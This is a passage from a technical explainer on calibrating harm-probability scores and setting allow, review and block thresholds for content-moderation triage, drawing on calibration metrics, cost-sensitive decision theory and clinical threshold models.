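If two groups have the same v and the same m but different prevalence, their false-alarm rates must differ, unless the classifier flags no benign items or no harmful ones. With more possible scores, a calibrated classifier could have the same miss rate and the same false-alarm rate in both groups at one particular threshold. But v would then have to differ, and a flagged item from the group with lower prevalence would be less likely to be harmful.

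An operator can bring the error rates closer together by setting a different threshold for each language, but the system would then treat posts with the same probability of harm differently. Different thresholds would also raise the total expected loss if misses, wrong blocks and reviews each carry the same loss in both languages. Choosing between equal treatment of equal risk and equal error rates is a policy decision, and calibration measures cannot determine which to choose. Reporting miss and false-alarm rates for each group at least shows the consequences.

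### Errors in classes the classifier did not predict

With more than two classes, ECE usually measures calibration only for the predicted class. Suppose a classifier gives each of 1,000 posts the same probabilities: 0.6 for benign, 0.3 for spam and 0.1 for threats of violence. If 600 of the posts are benign, 100 are spam and 300 are threats, the predicted class is right 60% of the time and ECE is zero. But threats are three times as common as the classifier estimates. A platform that sends posts to an urgent queue when the estimated probability of a threat exceeds 0.2 would miss all 300 threats.

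Classwise calibration requires each class's probability to match how often that class occurs. In the example, the gaps are 0 for benign posts, 0.2 for spam and 0.2 for threats. Joint calibration is stricter, because among posts given the same list of probabilities, every class must occur as often as the list predicts. Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues (2024) note in *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors* that joint calibration becomes substantially harder to estimate as the number of classes grows. For triage among several kinds of harm, an analyst can compute classwise error for the classes that trigger an action. With only two classes, calibrating the harm probability also calibrates the benign probability, which is 1 minus the harm probability.

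Classwise checks matter most when some classes are rare. *Calibrate* (2022) compared models trained on data with different degrees of imbalance. As imbalance increased, calibration stayed good for the majority class, but the models became more overconfident on the minority classes. *Class-wise and reduced calibration methods* (2022) found that correcting each class separately helped only marginally on a balanced dataset but was especially useful on imbalanced ones.

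Some studies instead split the test items by their true class and compute ECE separately for harmful and benign items. This does not measure whether the score is calibrated, because both values can be large even when calibration is perfect. Suppose 1,000 items each have a predicted harm probability of 0.8 and exactly 800 are harmful, so the score is perfectly calibrated. Confidence is 0.8 in both classes, but accuracy is 1 among the harmful items and 0 among the benign ones, which gives gaps of 0.2 and 0.8. These gaps appear because the items were split by true class, which an operator who sees a score of 0.8 does not yet know.

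Splitting results by true class can still be useful because it shows which kind of error dominates. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) examined classifiers for 25 clinical conditions. When calibration error was high for patients who had the condition, setting aside the least confident predictions was less likely to improve the ranking of the rest. Miss and false-alarm rates show much the same problem and are easier to interpret.

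### When human labellers disagree

In all the examples so far, each item has one correct label. But in content moderation and medicine, qualified people often disagree about the label. Many datasets choose it by majority vote, and the classifier is then "correct" when it agrees with the majority.

Suppose 60% of labellers consider each of 1,000 posts harmful, so the majority label for every post is "harmful". A classifier that gives each post a harm probability of 0.6 matches the labellers' opinions exactly, but its ECE against the majority labels is 0.4 because it agrees with the majority every time with only 0.6 confidence. A classifier that gives each post a probability of 1 has an ECE of 0. The system would review these contested posts if it used the first classifier's scores and block them all if it used the second's.

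A classifier can have a low ECE even when its probabilities don't match how people divide on each case. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) used pairs of sentences, each with 100 human judgements about whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. An artificial classifier that output the exact share of votes for each answer had an ECE of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, a real language model. Temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's ECE to 0.03, but the average distance between its probabilities and the vote shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The dataset contains only pairs that had divided an initial group of labellers, so the effect would be smaller on ordinary data.

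Majority labels also bias the temperature itself. If 70% of labellers choose one class, using the majority label means counting that class as certain, which favours a lower temperature and more extreme scores. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, built a small artificial dataset in which labels were split in this way across a third of the region the classes occupy. Temperature scaling reduced ECE against majority labels from 3.3% to 1.1%, but raised ECE against individual labellers' answers from 6.3% to 9.6%.

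Keeping individual answers largely solves this problem. Tao and colleagues fitted temperatures for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10H, a set of small images with about 51 labels each. Fitting to majority labels gave a temperature of 2.03 and an ECE of 4.3% against individual answers, while fitting to full vote shares gave a temperature of 3.18 and an ECE of 1.5%. Using one randomly chosen answer per image worked as well as using all of them, because random answers reproduce the vote shares on average across the calibration set. An operator who already stores individual answers can make this correction without collecting more labels. Tao and colleagues found similar gains on skin images, but they simulated the dermatologists' disagreements, so those results are weaker evidence about medical practice.

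The share of annotators who label a post harmful depends on who the annotators are. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) compared scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, with the share of annotators who considered posts containing reclaimed slurs to be hate speech. The average gap was 0.30 when the post's author was assumed to belong to the group the slur refers to, and 0.22 when the author was assumed not to. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) evaluates moderation separately against each demographic group's own ratings of toxicity. With either approach, the same score can be well calibrated by one group's standards and badly calibrated by another's. A platform has to decide whose judgement its harm probability should predict before it can measure calibration.

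### Which checks should accompany ECE?

Each of the following checks can expose an error that a low ECE hides, but each has its own blind spot:

| Check | What it exposes | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability diagram with extra detail near 0.05 and 0.90 | Gaps that change decisions on few items | Groups whose errors cancel at the same score |
| Average score and harm rate by group and score range | Errors that cancel between groups | Groups that nobody listed |
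| NLL or Brier score, compared with a constant forecast and with the recalibrated scores | Rare confident errors and uninformative scores | Which decisions go wrong, and for whom |
| Miss and false-alarm rates by group, and the share of blocks that are wrong | Harmful items allowed, benign items stopped | Whether the scores would still work at other thresholds |
| Classwise calibration error | Wrong probabilities for classes other than the predicted one | Errors that appear only when several class probabilities are considered together |
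| Comparison with individual labellers' answers | False certainty created by majority votes | The views of people who were not asked |

### What a low ECE does establish

A low ECE still provides useful guarantees if the analyst computes it from harm probabilities on enough representative items. The average score cannot differ from the prevalence by more than the ECE, so the scores estimate the total amount of harmful material well. Large errors must also be rare. With an ECE of 0.0045, at most 9% of items can have scores that are wrong by five percentage points or more, and at most 1% by 45 points or more.

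Calibrated scores also let an operator adjust the thresholds when the consequences of errors change, without retraining the classifier. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) warns that this benefit can be negligible. A classifier that gives only two scores, one on each side of its original threshold, is easy to calibrate, but moving the threshold between those scores doesn't change any decisions.

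ECE also limits the extra loss from miscalibration. With the losses used here, acting on the stated scores instead of making the best decisions those scores allow adds, on average, at most about 21 times the ECE per item. The worst case is an item that scores just under 0.05 but is certain to be harmful. Allowing it loses 20 units, blocking it loses nothing, and the gap between its score and its true probability of harm is 0.95, so the ratio is 20/0.95, or about 21. An ECE of 0.0045 therefore guarantees only that the extra loss is below about 950 units per 10,000 items, when allowing everything at 1% prevalence would lose 2,000. To guarantee an extra loss below 100 units would require an ECE below 0.0005.

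## How are the thresholds between allow, review and block set?

An operator sets the thresholds by comparing the expected loss of each action at every harm probability p. In the triage example, where a miss costs 20 units, a wrong block 10 and a review 1, the expected losses with reviewers who never make mistakes are

allow: 20p

block: 10(1 − p)

review: 1.

The expected loss is 20p for allowing an item, 10(1 − p) for blocking it and 1 for reviewing it. At p = 0.03, these losses are 0.6, 9.7 and 1, so the system should allow the item. At p = 0.30, they are 6, 7 and 1, so the system should review it. Reviewing has a lower expected loss than allowing when 20p is above 1, which means p is above 0.05, and a lower expected loss than blocking when 10(1 − p) is above 1, which means p is below 0.90.

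Write M for the loss from a missed harmful item, B for the loss from a wrong block and R for the price of a review. The general formulas are

lower threshold = R/M

upper threshold = 1 − R/B.

The thresholds depend only on the ratios between the losses, so doubling all three losses doesn't change them. Doubling M alone halves the lower threshold to 0.025 and leaves the upper one at 0.90.

As reviews become more expensive, the two thresholds move towards each other. They meet when

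R = MB/(M + B) = 200/30, or about 6.67.

If a review costs more than 6.67, no item is worth reviewing, and a single threshold of B/(M + B) = 1/3 separates allowing from blocking. At p = 1/3, allowing and blocking both have an expected cost of 6.67. The better automatic action never has a higher expected cost than this, so even a perfect review can't save more. The threshold is below 0.5 because a miss costs twice as much as a wrong block.

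### Chow's reject option and unequal losses

C. K. Chow published the best-known form of this rule in 1970, for classifiers that may decline to classify an item. It assigns a loss of 1 to every error and a loss of c to declining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the two-class form, in which the classifier declines when p lies between c and 1 − c. The formulas above give the same result with M = B = 1 and R = c. At c = 0.2, the classifier declines when p is between 0.2 and 0.8. At c = 0.5 or more, declining never lowers the expected loss.

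*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the theory for errors with unequal costs, which can be money, wasted time or the severity of an illness. The best decision depends on a single number, the threshold, when there are two actions, and on two numbers, R/M and R/B, when review is added as a third.

The losses can also differ from item to item. Elkan gives an example of a bank that approves or refuses card payments. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, refusing a legitimate one loses $20, approving a fraudulent payment of x dollars loses x, and approving a legitimate one gains 0.02x. The bank should refuse when the probability of fraud is above

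(20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x).

This threshold is about 0.23 for a $50 payment and 0.04 for a $1,000 payment. The bank should therefore refuse some large payments that are 95% likely to be legitimate. A platform could similarly increase M with the number of people likely to see a post, which would lower the threshold for reviewing widely shared posts.

Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. A well-known German credit dataset came with a cost of 1 for refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid it, and 0 for refusing someone who would have defaulted. But the bank has the same money after either refusal, so the forgone profit should appear as a gain of 1 on each approved good loan. The correction doesn't change which loans to refuse here, since the bank should still refuse when the chance of default is above 1/6, but it does change the totals used to compare policies.

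### Reviewers who make mistakes

Human reviewers are not perfect. If they miss 10% of harmful items and wrongly block 5% of benign ones, the expected loss of a review is

1 + 0.10 × 20p + 0.05 × 10(1 − p) = 1.5 + 1.5p.

Setting this equal to 20p gives a lower threshold of 1.5/18.5, or about 0.081. Setting it equal to 10(1 − p) gives an upper threshold of 8.5/11.5, or about 0.739. With a miss rate of m and a false-alarm rate of f among reviewers, the general formulas are

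lower threshold = (R + fB) / ((1 − m)M + fB)

upper threshold = ((1 − f)B − R) / ((1 − f)B + mM).

The upper threshold moves much further than the lower one because most items near it are harmful, and reviewers let a tenth of harmful items through. At p = 0.80, the expected loss is 2 units for blocking and 2.7 for an imperfect review. The most a review can cost and still be worthwhile also falls, from 6.67 to 5.67 units.

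Harm done while an item waits for review works the same way. If a harmful post stays online and does a tenth of its damage during the wait, the expected loss of a review rises by 2p even if the reviewer is perfect.

Doctors face a similar choice between treating a patient, ordering a test and doing neither. In 1975 Pauker and Kassirer described the treatment threshold, the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good when no further test is available. In 1980 they extended the model to three options. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes these as excluding the diagnosis, investigating further and starting treatment.

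*The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) gives Pauker and Kassirer's formulas for an imperfect test, which are the formulas above with R = 0. For the same imperfect reviewers, they give thresholds of 0.027 and 0.826. At 0.027, a verdict of "harmful" would raise the probability to exactly 1/3, the single threshold for acting without a reviewer. Below 0.027, even that verdict would not justify a block, so the review could not change the decision. At 0.826, a verdict of "benign" would lower the probability to exactly 1/3.

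De Rooij and colleagues point out that a test with a cost may not be worthwhile just above the lower threshold. In the triage example, a test cost of 1 unit raises that threshold from 0.027 to 0.081.

These formulas assume that reviewers have the same error rate at every score. They may do worse on borderline items, which they see most often. An operator can check this by having a second panel judge a sample of reviewed items from several score ranges.

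### When there are too few reviewers

The calculation so far allows as many reviews as the thresholds call for. If the queue is longer than the reviewers can handle, the operator has to decide which items to leave to the automatic system. Consider 1,000 items between the thresholds of 0.05 and 0.90, with perfect reviewers who have time for only 400:

| Items | Harm probability | Best automatic action | Expected loss per item |
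|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.08 | Allow | 1.6 |
| 200 | 0.12 | Allow | 2.4 |
| 200 | 0.20 | Allow | 4.0 |
| 200 | 0.40 | Block | 6.0 |
| 100 | 0.80 | Block | 2.0 |

The reviewers should take the items with the largest expected loss under the best automatic action, which are those with harm probabilities of 0.20 and 0.40. This gives a total loss of 1,560 units, including 400 for the reviews. Choosing 400 items at random would raise the total to about 2,300 on average. Starting with the highest harm probabilities would raise it to 1,760, because it uses 100 reviews on items at 0.80, which the system could block at an average loss of only 2.

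The operator can choose the best set of items for review by raising the review penalty in the formulas until the items fit in the queue. A penalty of 3 gives thresholds of 3/20 = 0.15 and 1 − 3/10 = 0.70, with exactly 400 items between them. One unit of the penalty accounts for the reviewer's time, and the other two account for the limited places in the queue. With the imperfect reviewers described earlier, the same penalty would narrow the review range to about 0.19 to 0.57.

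The same calculation gives the value of extra review capacity. One more review would go to an item at 0.12 and save 2.4 − 1 = 1.4 units. Adding staff is therefore worthwhile if each extra review costs less than 1.4 units above the usual cost of a review.

*Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains Chow's result that the slope of the curve relating errors to rejections equals the rejection threshold. At a threshold of 0.3, declining to classify another 1% of all items reduces the share misclassified by about 0.3 percentage points. Each further rejection removes fewer errors.

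### Net benefit and decision curves

A classifier's value depends on the threshold at which someone uses it. Vickers and Elkin turned this idea into a method for comparing medical prediction models in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). For a threshold t, they define

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t),

where TP is the number of true positives flagged, FP is the number of false positives and n is the number of items. The factor t/(1 − t), the odds at the threshold, converts false positives into the same unit as true positives.

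At t = 0.05 the odds are 1 to 19, so 19 false alarms offset the benefit of one correct flag. The triage losses give the same ratio when reviewers are perfect. Reviewing a harmful item adds a loss of 1 but avoids a loss of 20, a net gain of 19, while reviewing a benign item only adds the loss of 1.

Suppose that a classifier scores 10,000 items at 1% prevalence, and that 80 of the 100 harmful items and 400 of the benign ones score above 0.05. Its net benefit is

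0.0080 − 0.0400/19 = 0.0059.

The result is as good as finding 59 harmful items with no false alarms. Flagging nothing has a net benefit of 0, and flagging everything has a net benefit of −0.042. Sending the 480 flagged items to reviewers reduces the loss by 19 × 59, or about 1,120 units, from the 2,000 lost by allowing everything.

Triage also has an upper threshold, above which the system blocks items automatically. Blocking a harmful item instead of reviewing it saves 1 unit, while blocking a benign one adds 9, so the threshold is 0.90, where the odds of harm are 9 to 1. If 50 of the harmful items and 2 of the benign ones score above 0.90, automatic blocking saves a further 50 − 18 = 32 units and brings the total loss to 848 units. In this example, nearly all of the classifier's value comes from the lower threshold.

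A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, alongside curves for acting on everyone and on no one. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, drew one for 740 men whose doctors had recommended a prostate biopsy, 192 of whom had cancer. Using a statistical model to choose whom to biopsy had a higher net benefit than biopsying everyone at thresholds above about 10%, and a higher net benefit than biopsying no one at thresholds up to about 90%.

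Net benefit reflects both ranking and calibration. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine dividing every predicted risk by ten, so that a man with a 40% risk of aggressive cancer hears that it is 4% and declines a biopsy he would otherwise have had. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* accordingly recalibrates the best model with a sigmoid correction before calculating net benefit. At a single threshold, though, errors in predicted risk affect net benefit only if they move an item across that threshold.

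### Thresholds for scores that are somewhat miscalibrated

The formulas assume that stated probabilities are correct. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that Chow's rule needs exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues found that the rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are significantly wrong, and proposed a separate reject threshold for each class.

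Rothblum and Yona keep a single score but adjust the threshold. Their rule minimizes worst-case regret, the extra loss compared with the best threshold in hindsight. The user only has to state how large the calibration error might be.

The lower triage threshold works like the 0.05 treatment threshold in the doctor example, with review in place of treatment. Suppose an item scores 0.04 and the score could be off by up to 0.08 in either direction, so the true harm probability is between 0 and 0.12. If it is 0.12, allowing the item has an expected loss of 2.4 units, 1.4 more than a review. If it is 0, reviewing the item wastes 1 unit. The system should review the item because allowing it has the larger possible regret.

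If the score could be wrong by only 0.05, the true probability would be at most 0.09. The loss from allowing the item would then exceed the loss from a review by at most 0.8 units, and the system should allow it. The two regrets are equal when the possible error is 0.06.

Rothblum and Yona prove a general formula. Let t be a threshold below 0.5 and α the largest possible error at any score, also below 0.5. The adjusted threshold is

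t if α is at most t

2t − α if α is between t and 2t

0 if α is above 2t.

Errors smaller than t do not move the threshold, because overestimates and underestimates of the same size cause the same regret. Larger errors lower it, because a true probability cannot be below zero, which limits the regret an overestimate can cause. With t = 0.05, the threshold falls to 0.04 at an error of 0.06 and to 0.02 at an error of 0.08.

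The adjustment reverses direction near the top of the scale, where a threshold of 0.90 rises once the possible error is above 0.10. Rothblum and Yona study decisions between two actions, so applying their formula to each triage threshold separately goes beyond what they prove.

When the user knows only the expected calibration error (ECE), the adjusted threshold is much more sensitive. It again stays at 0.05 until ECE exceeds 0.05, then falls to 0.04 at an ECE of about 0.0505 and almost to zero at 0.053. It falls this quickly because a limit on the average error still allows very large errors on a small share of items. A triage classifier at 1% prevalence should have an ECE far below 0.05 on ordinary traffic, so the adjustment is more relevant to groups missing from the calibration set or to classifiers fitted on very little data.

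Rothblum and Yona tested the rule on data from 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injury, 23% of whom died within six months. They fitted a logistic regression to predict death. When they trained it on a small share of the patients, the adjusted thresholds gave a higher net benefit than the standard ones. With more training data, assuming a large calibration error made decisions too cautious and lowered net benefit. These results are averages over standard thresholds drawn evenly from 0 to 1. The rule changes only thresholds near 0 or 1, so part of the gain may come from thresholds that no doctor would use.

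They also examined patients who had hypoxia, a lack of oxygen, before or at admission. The model did not include hypoxia as a variable, and its predictions were much worse calibrated for these patients than for the others. At some thresholds, using the model was worse for them than ignoring it. Adjusting the thresholds for an assumed ECE of 0.2 almost eliminated this harm.

Over 100 random splits of the data, adjusting for the model's actual ECE slightly increased net benefit, whereas adjusting for its maximum error often reduced it. The few patients with high predicted risks had large calibration errors, and the maximum-error rule applied the same caution to everyone else. These results come from one dataset, and in practice an operator would have to guess the size of the error in advance.

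Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) reach a more permissive conclusion in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* by seeking a different guarantee. They call a forecast decision-calibrated if it is right on average among the cases that lead to the same action. In triage, the average score would have to match the harm rate within each group of allowed, reviewed and blocked items. If this holds and the operator knows nothing else about the errors, no other rule based on the scores has a better worst case than the ordinary thresholds.

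Three averages are much easier to check than full calibration, but they can be correct despite a serious error in the scores. Suppose the system allows 9,500 items with a score of 0.002 and 400 with a score of 0.04. The scores imply 19 + 16 = 35 harmful items. If all 35 are among the 400, the average for allowed items is still correct, but the harm rate at 0.04 is nearly 9% and reviewing those 400 items would save 300 units. An operator with labels near the threshold should use them rather than rely on the worst-case guarantee.

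Kiyani and colleagues show that when scores are calibrated only within bins, the rule with the best worst-case result is to act on each bin's average. For another weak form of calibration, they tested a cautious rule on bicycle-rental and house-price data. On ordinary test data, the cautious rule had slightly lower average utility than the standard rule (0.463 versus 0.474 for the bicycles), but it had higher utility under the outcomes that were worst for the standard rule (0.412 versus 0.393).

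### What if nobody can state the losses?

Many practitioners object that they cannot quantify these losses. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* states that the profit from a correct decision and the loss from a wrong one are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. *The threshold model revisited* states that few clinicians use the threshold model at the bedside, and that physicians often act at probabilities above or below the thresholds it prescribes.

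Health workers' stated thresholds for treating tuberculosis can be much higher than calculated ones. De Rooij and colleagues reviewed studies that asked health workers at what probability of tuberculosis they would treat, then calculated a threshold from the harms and benefits. In Rwanda, 28 participants gave an average of 52.5%, while the calculated thresholds ranged from 2.7% to 11.9%. Among 242 participants in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, the stated threshold was 25% and the calculated ones ranged from 2.0% to 5.9%. At a threshold of 52.5%, an unnecessary treatment counts as slightly worse than a missed case, whereas at 2.7% a missed case counts as 36 times worse than an unnecessary treatment.

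One possible explanation is that clinicians give more weight to harm they cause by treating than to harm they allow by not treating. The evidence is mixed, as including cost and regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9% in Rwanda but lowered it from 2.9% to 2.0% in the South Asian study. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on how best to determine a treatment threshold.

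Any pair of thresholds implies a set of relative losses, even if the operator refuses to state them. An operator who reviews everything between 0.20 and 0.80 is acting as if a miss and a wrong block are each five times as bad as a review. Vickers and colleagues point out in their guide that a doctor can't use a predicted risk of 40% to make a decision without knowing whether 40% is high or low. They suggest asking how many biopsies the doctor would accept to find one serious cancer. A doctor who would do no more than ten has a threshold of 10%, and so treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

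A range for each loss is often easier to agree on than a single figure. If a miss is as bad as 10 to 40 reviews, and a wrong block as bad as 5 to 20, the lower threshold is between 0.025 and 0.10 and the upper one is between 0.80 and 0.95. Anywhere in these ranges, the system should allow items below 0.025, review those from 0.10 to 0.80 and block those above 0.95. The exact losses matter only for items between 0.025 and 0.10 or between 0.80 and 0.95, and the operator can count these. If 10 and 40 seem equally likely for a miss, the lower threshold should use their average, 25, which gives 0.04. Averaging 0.025 and 0.10 instead would give 0.0625 and send too few items to review.

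Decision curves can also be used with a range of thresholds. In the biopsy study, Vickers, Cronin and colleagues judged that most men's thresholds would lie between 10% and 40%. The model had the highest net benefit throughout that range, so there was no need to choose a single threshold. The study of bleeding after tonsillectomy used thresholds from 5% to 20%. The lower limit was above the usual bleeding rate, and not intervening would have been unreasonable at risks above the upper limit. This approach works only if one classifier is best across the whole range. If two curves cross within it, the choice still depends on the losses.

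An organization can also set limits on errors by policy. *Application of GRADE* describes directly asking members of a guideline panel on diagnosing cow's milk allergy for their testing and treatment thresholds, to learn how much uncertainty they would tolerate. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* limits the share of items that the classifier may reject, so its method needs neither error costs nor probabilities.

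A limit on errors implies a judgment about how bad a wrong block is compared with a review. Suppose a platform requires at least 95% of its automatic blocks to be correct. If half of the blocked items have a calibrated score of 0.99 and half have 0.91, the platform meets the limit exactly. But it is blocking some items that have a 9% chance of being benign, which makes sense only if a wrong block is at most about 11 times as bad as a review. If the platform instead requires every blocked item to have a harm probability of at least 0.95, it is treating a wrong block as 20 times as bad as a review. The people who set the limit can work out this ratio and check whether they agree with it.

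## When does triage need calibrated probabilities, and when is a ranking enough?

With two classes, temperature scaling never changes the order of the items, so a system that uses raw scores can make exactly the same decisions as one that uses corrected scores if its thresholds are adjusted to match. Scaling raises the odds of harm to the power 1/T, so raising the odds at a corrected threshold to the power T gives the odds at the matching raw threshold. At T = 2, a corrected threshold of 0.05 (odds of 1 to 19) matches a raw threshold of about 0.0028 (1 to 361), and a corrected threshold of 0.90 (9 to 1) matches a raw threshold of about 0.988 (81 to 1).

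The temperature matters when the thresholds come from costs. The lower threshold of 0.05, for example, is a true harm probability, so it works only for scores close to true probabilities. An operator can avoid depending on the temperature by refitting the thresholds to the scores, such as by trying many pairs on labelled items and keeping the pair with the lowest total loss. On raw scores, that search would end near 0.0028 and 0.988.

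Thresholds tuned on raw scores no longer work as intended once the scores are rescaled. Suppose an operator has tuned thresholds of 0.0028 and 0.988 on raw scores, and an engineer then turns on scaling with T = 2. The system now allows only items with a corrected score below 0.0028, which corresponds to a raw score below about 0.000008, so nearly all the traffic goes to review.

### When a ranking is enough

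A ranking is often enough when the review quota is fixed. Suppose a platform never blocks items automatically and its reviewers can check 400 items a day. Reviewing an item instead of allowing it saves 20p − 1 units on average, where p is the harm probability. This saving grows with p, so the reviewers should take the 400 highest-scoring items, whatever the exact scores. But the ranking alone doesn't show whether the 400th item is worth reviewing. If its harm probability is 0.02, reviewing it loses 0.6 units on average.

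A ranking is also enough when the operator tunes a threshold on labelled data to reach a target error rate. To catch 95% of harmful items, an operator with 200 labelled harmful items can set the threshold at the eleventh-lowest score, so that 190 of them are at or above it. Temperature scaling would shift the scores and the threshold together, so the system would flag the same items.

Tuning for the lowest total loss works the same way. It amounts to finding the raw scores at which 5% and 90% of items are harmful, so it calibrates the classifier at only those two points. If the loss from a miss doubles to 40, an operator with calibrated scores can halve the lower threshold to 0.025, but one with tuned thresholds has to search the labelled items again.

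### When the size of the score matters

In the following examples, a network is overconfident and scaling with T = 2 makes its scores correct.

Triage needs calibrated probabilities when the loss from missing a harmful item varies by item. Suppose a widely shared post has a true harm probability of 0.02 and would cause a loss of 200 units if it were harmful and missed, while an ordinary post has a probability of 0.10 and a loss of 20 units. The expected losses from allowing them are 4 and 2 units, so both need review and the widely shared post is more urgent. Their raw scores are 0.0004 and 0.012, which imply expected losses of only 0.08 and 0.24 units. A system that used the raw scores as probabilities would allow both posts and rank the ordinary one as more urgent. Scaling can therefore change the order of the expected losses even though it preserves the order of the scores.

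Applying a single policy to several models requires their scores to be on a common scale. Suppose the overconfident network scores images and a well-calibrated model scores text. An image with a raw score of 0.02 has a true harm probability of 0.125, but in a shared queue it would rank below a text with a score of 0.05, whose harm probability is only about 0.05. Tuning a separate threshold for each model would not correct the order of the shared queue.

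The score's value, not only its rank, also matters when a system combines it with other evidence. Suppose users report 5% of harmful posts and 0.5% of benign ones, and that within each group, reports are unrelated to the score. By Bayes' rule, a report then multiplies the odds of harm by 10. If a post has a harm probability of 0.02, its odds are 1 to 49. A report raises them to 10 to 49, a probability of 0.17, so the post should go to review. If the system used the raw score of 0.0004 instead, the same calculation would give 0.004 and the system would allow the post.

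The operator can forecast missed harm by adding up the scores of the items the system allows. If the system allows 9,000 items with a calibrated harm probability of 0.004 each, about 36 of them are harmful. The raw scores would add up to only 0.15, so an operator using them would expect the system to miss almost nothing. Forecasting the length of the review queue only requires counting how many items usually fall between the thresholds, but the operator needs calibrated probabilities to estimate how many of those items reviewers will confirm as harmful.

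Triage also needs calibrated probabilities when people read the scores. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) describes a patient with a 30% chance of developing lung cancer. The prediction "no cancer" will most likely be correct, but a doctor who knew the risk was 30% might choose a very different care plan. The overconfident network would display this risk as 16%.

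Fisch and colleagues propose that a system withhold unreliable scores. They call a system selectively calibrated if, among the items whose scores it provides, those with score s are positive with frequency s. A second network, trained on artificially distorted data, selects which scores to provide. In tests on images and lung scans, this method reduced a summary measure of calibration error by 18% to 25% compared with simpler rules, such as withholding the least confident predictions. A single temperature cannot separate reliable scores from unreliable ones, because it treats a score of 0.30 the same way whether the item is familiar or unfamiliar.

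### Calibration and the gain from remapping scores

All these uses are decisions based on the same score. Foster and Vohra proved in the 1990s that predictions are calibrated exactly when no decision-maker who trusts them could gain by treating one score as if it were another, whatever the available actions and payoffs.

If items with score s are positive with frequency s, the action that looks best at that score is the best one, and remapping the scores cannot help. But suppose items scored 0.04 are harmful 8% of the time. The triage system allows them at an average loss of 1.6 units, although the loss from a review would be 1 unit. Treating 0.04 as 0.08 would save 0.6 units per item. Whenever the score and the frequency differ, some decision has a threshold between the two, and remapping would reduce the average loss from that decision.

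Swap regret is the average gain from the best remapping of scores in hindsight. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) shows that the best remapping replaces each score with its observed frequency, so swap regret equals the payoff gained by recalibrating the scores. A narrower definition lets the decision-maker replace only whole actions, for example by reviewing everything the system would have allowed. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) notes that replacing whole actions can never gain more than remapping each score separately.

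### Calibration decision loss

Hu and Wu turn the theorem into a measure of calibration error called calibration decision loss (CDL). CDL is the largest average gain that a decision-maker could get from recalibrating the scores, across all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. CDL is zero only if the scores are calibrated.

In one of their examples, a forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain on half of the days and 60% on the other half, but it rains on 20% of the first group and 80% of the second. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.2. Someone who takes an umbrella when rain is more likely than not loses nothing from this error, because each forecast is on the same side of 50% as the real frequency. The triage thresholds would also produce no loss, because all four probabilities fall in the review range. Someone with a threshold of 30% would lose by taking an umbrella on days when the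 real chance of rain is only 20%. The loss is greatest for someone with a threshold near 40% or 60%, and CDL is between 0.17 and 0.20.

Hu and Wu prove that CDL is at least the square of ECE and at most twice ECE. To see how CDL can be as small as the square, suppose that scores are spread evenly over almost the whole range from 0 to 1 and are all 0.02 too low, so ECE is 0.02. A decision-maker with a threshold of 0.5 chooses wrongly only for the 2% of items scored between 0.48 and 0.50. The loss on each is also small, because the two actions are almost equally good there. With a payoff of 1 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one, the average loss is about 0.0004, which is the square of ECE.

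At the other extreme, Hartline, Wu and Yang describe a forecaster who gives a 50.01% chance of rain on days that all turn out dry and 49.99% on days that all turn out wet. Someone with a threshold of 50% makes the wrong choice every day and loses 1 unit each time, about twice the ECE of 0.50. Hartline, Wu and Yang give ECE as the upper limit on CDL, but their example exceeds it, so the limit to use is twice ECE.

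This forecaster is also only 0.01 percentage points away from one who always says 50%, which would be perfectly calibrated, so measures that tolerate small shifts in the scores would rate the forecaster as nearly perfect. Hartline, Wu and Yang suggest adding a little random noise to such scores so that decision-makers can't act on meaningless differences. But in this extreme case the difference is meaningful, because swapping the two forecasts would predict the weather perfectly. Noise would hide this pattern, which a set of labelled outcomes would otherwise reveal.

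CDL suits a vendor who sells scores to customers with different costs. An operator who knows its costs can instead measure its loss from miscalibration. In the earlier example, where half of the 100 automatic blocks among 10,000 items were wrong, that loss is 400 units, or an average of 0.04 units per item.

### Estimating the loss from a sample

A serious practical weakness of CDL is that, when estimated from a sample, it can fail to distinguish a calibrated forecaster from a bad one, even if the sample is large. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with the calibrated forecaster from the discussion of truthful measures, whose probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Because no score occurs twice in a sample, a remapping chosen in hindsight could send each score to its own outcome, 0 or 1, and appear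 to gain at least 1/9. This apparent gain does not shrink as the sample grows.

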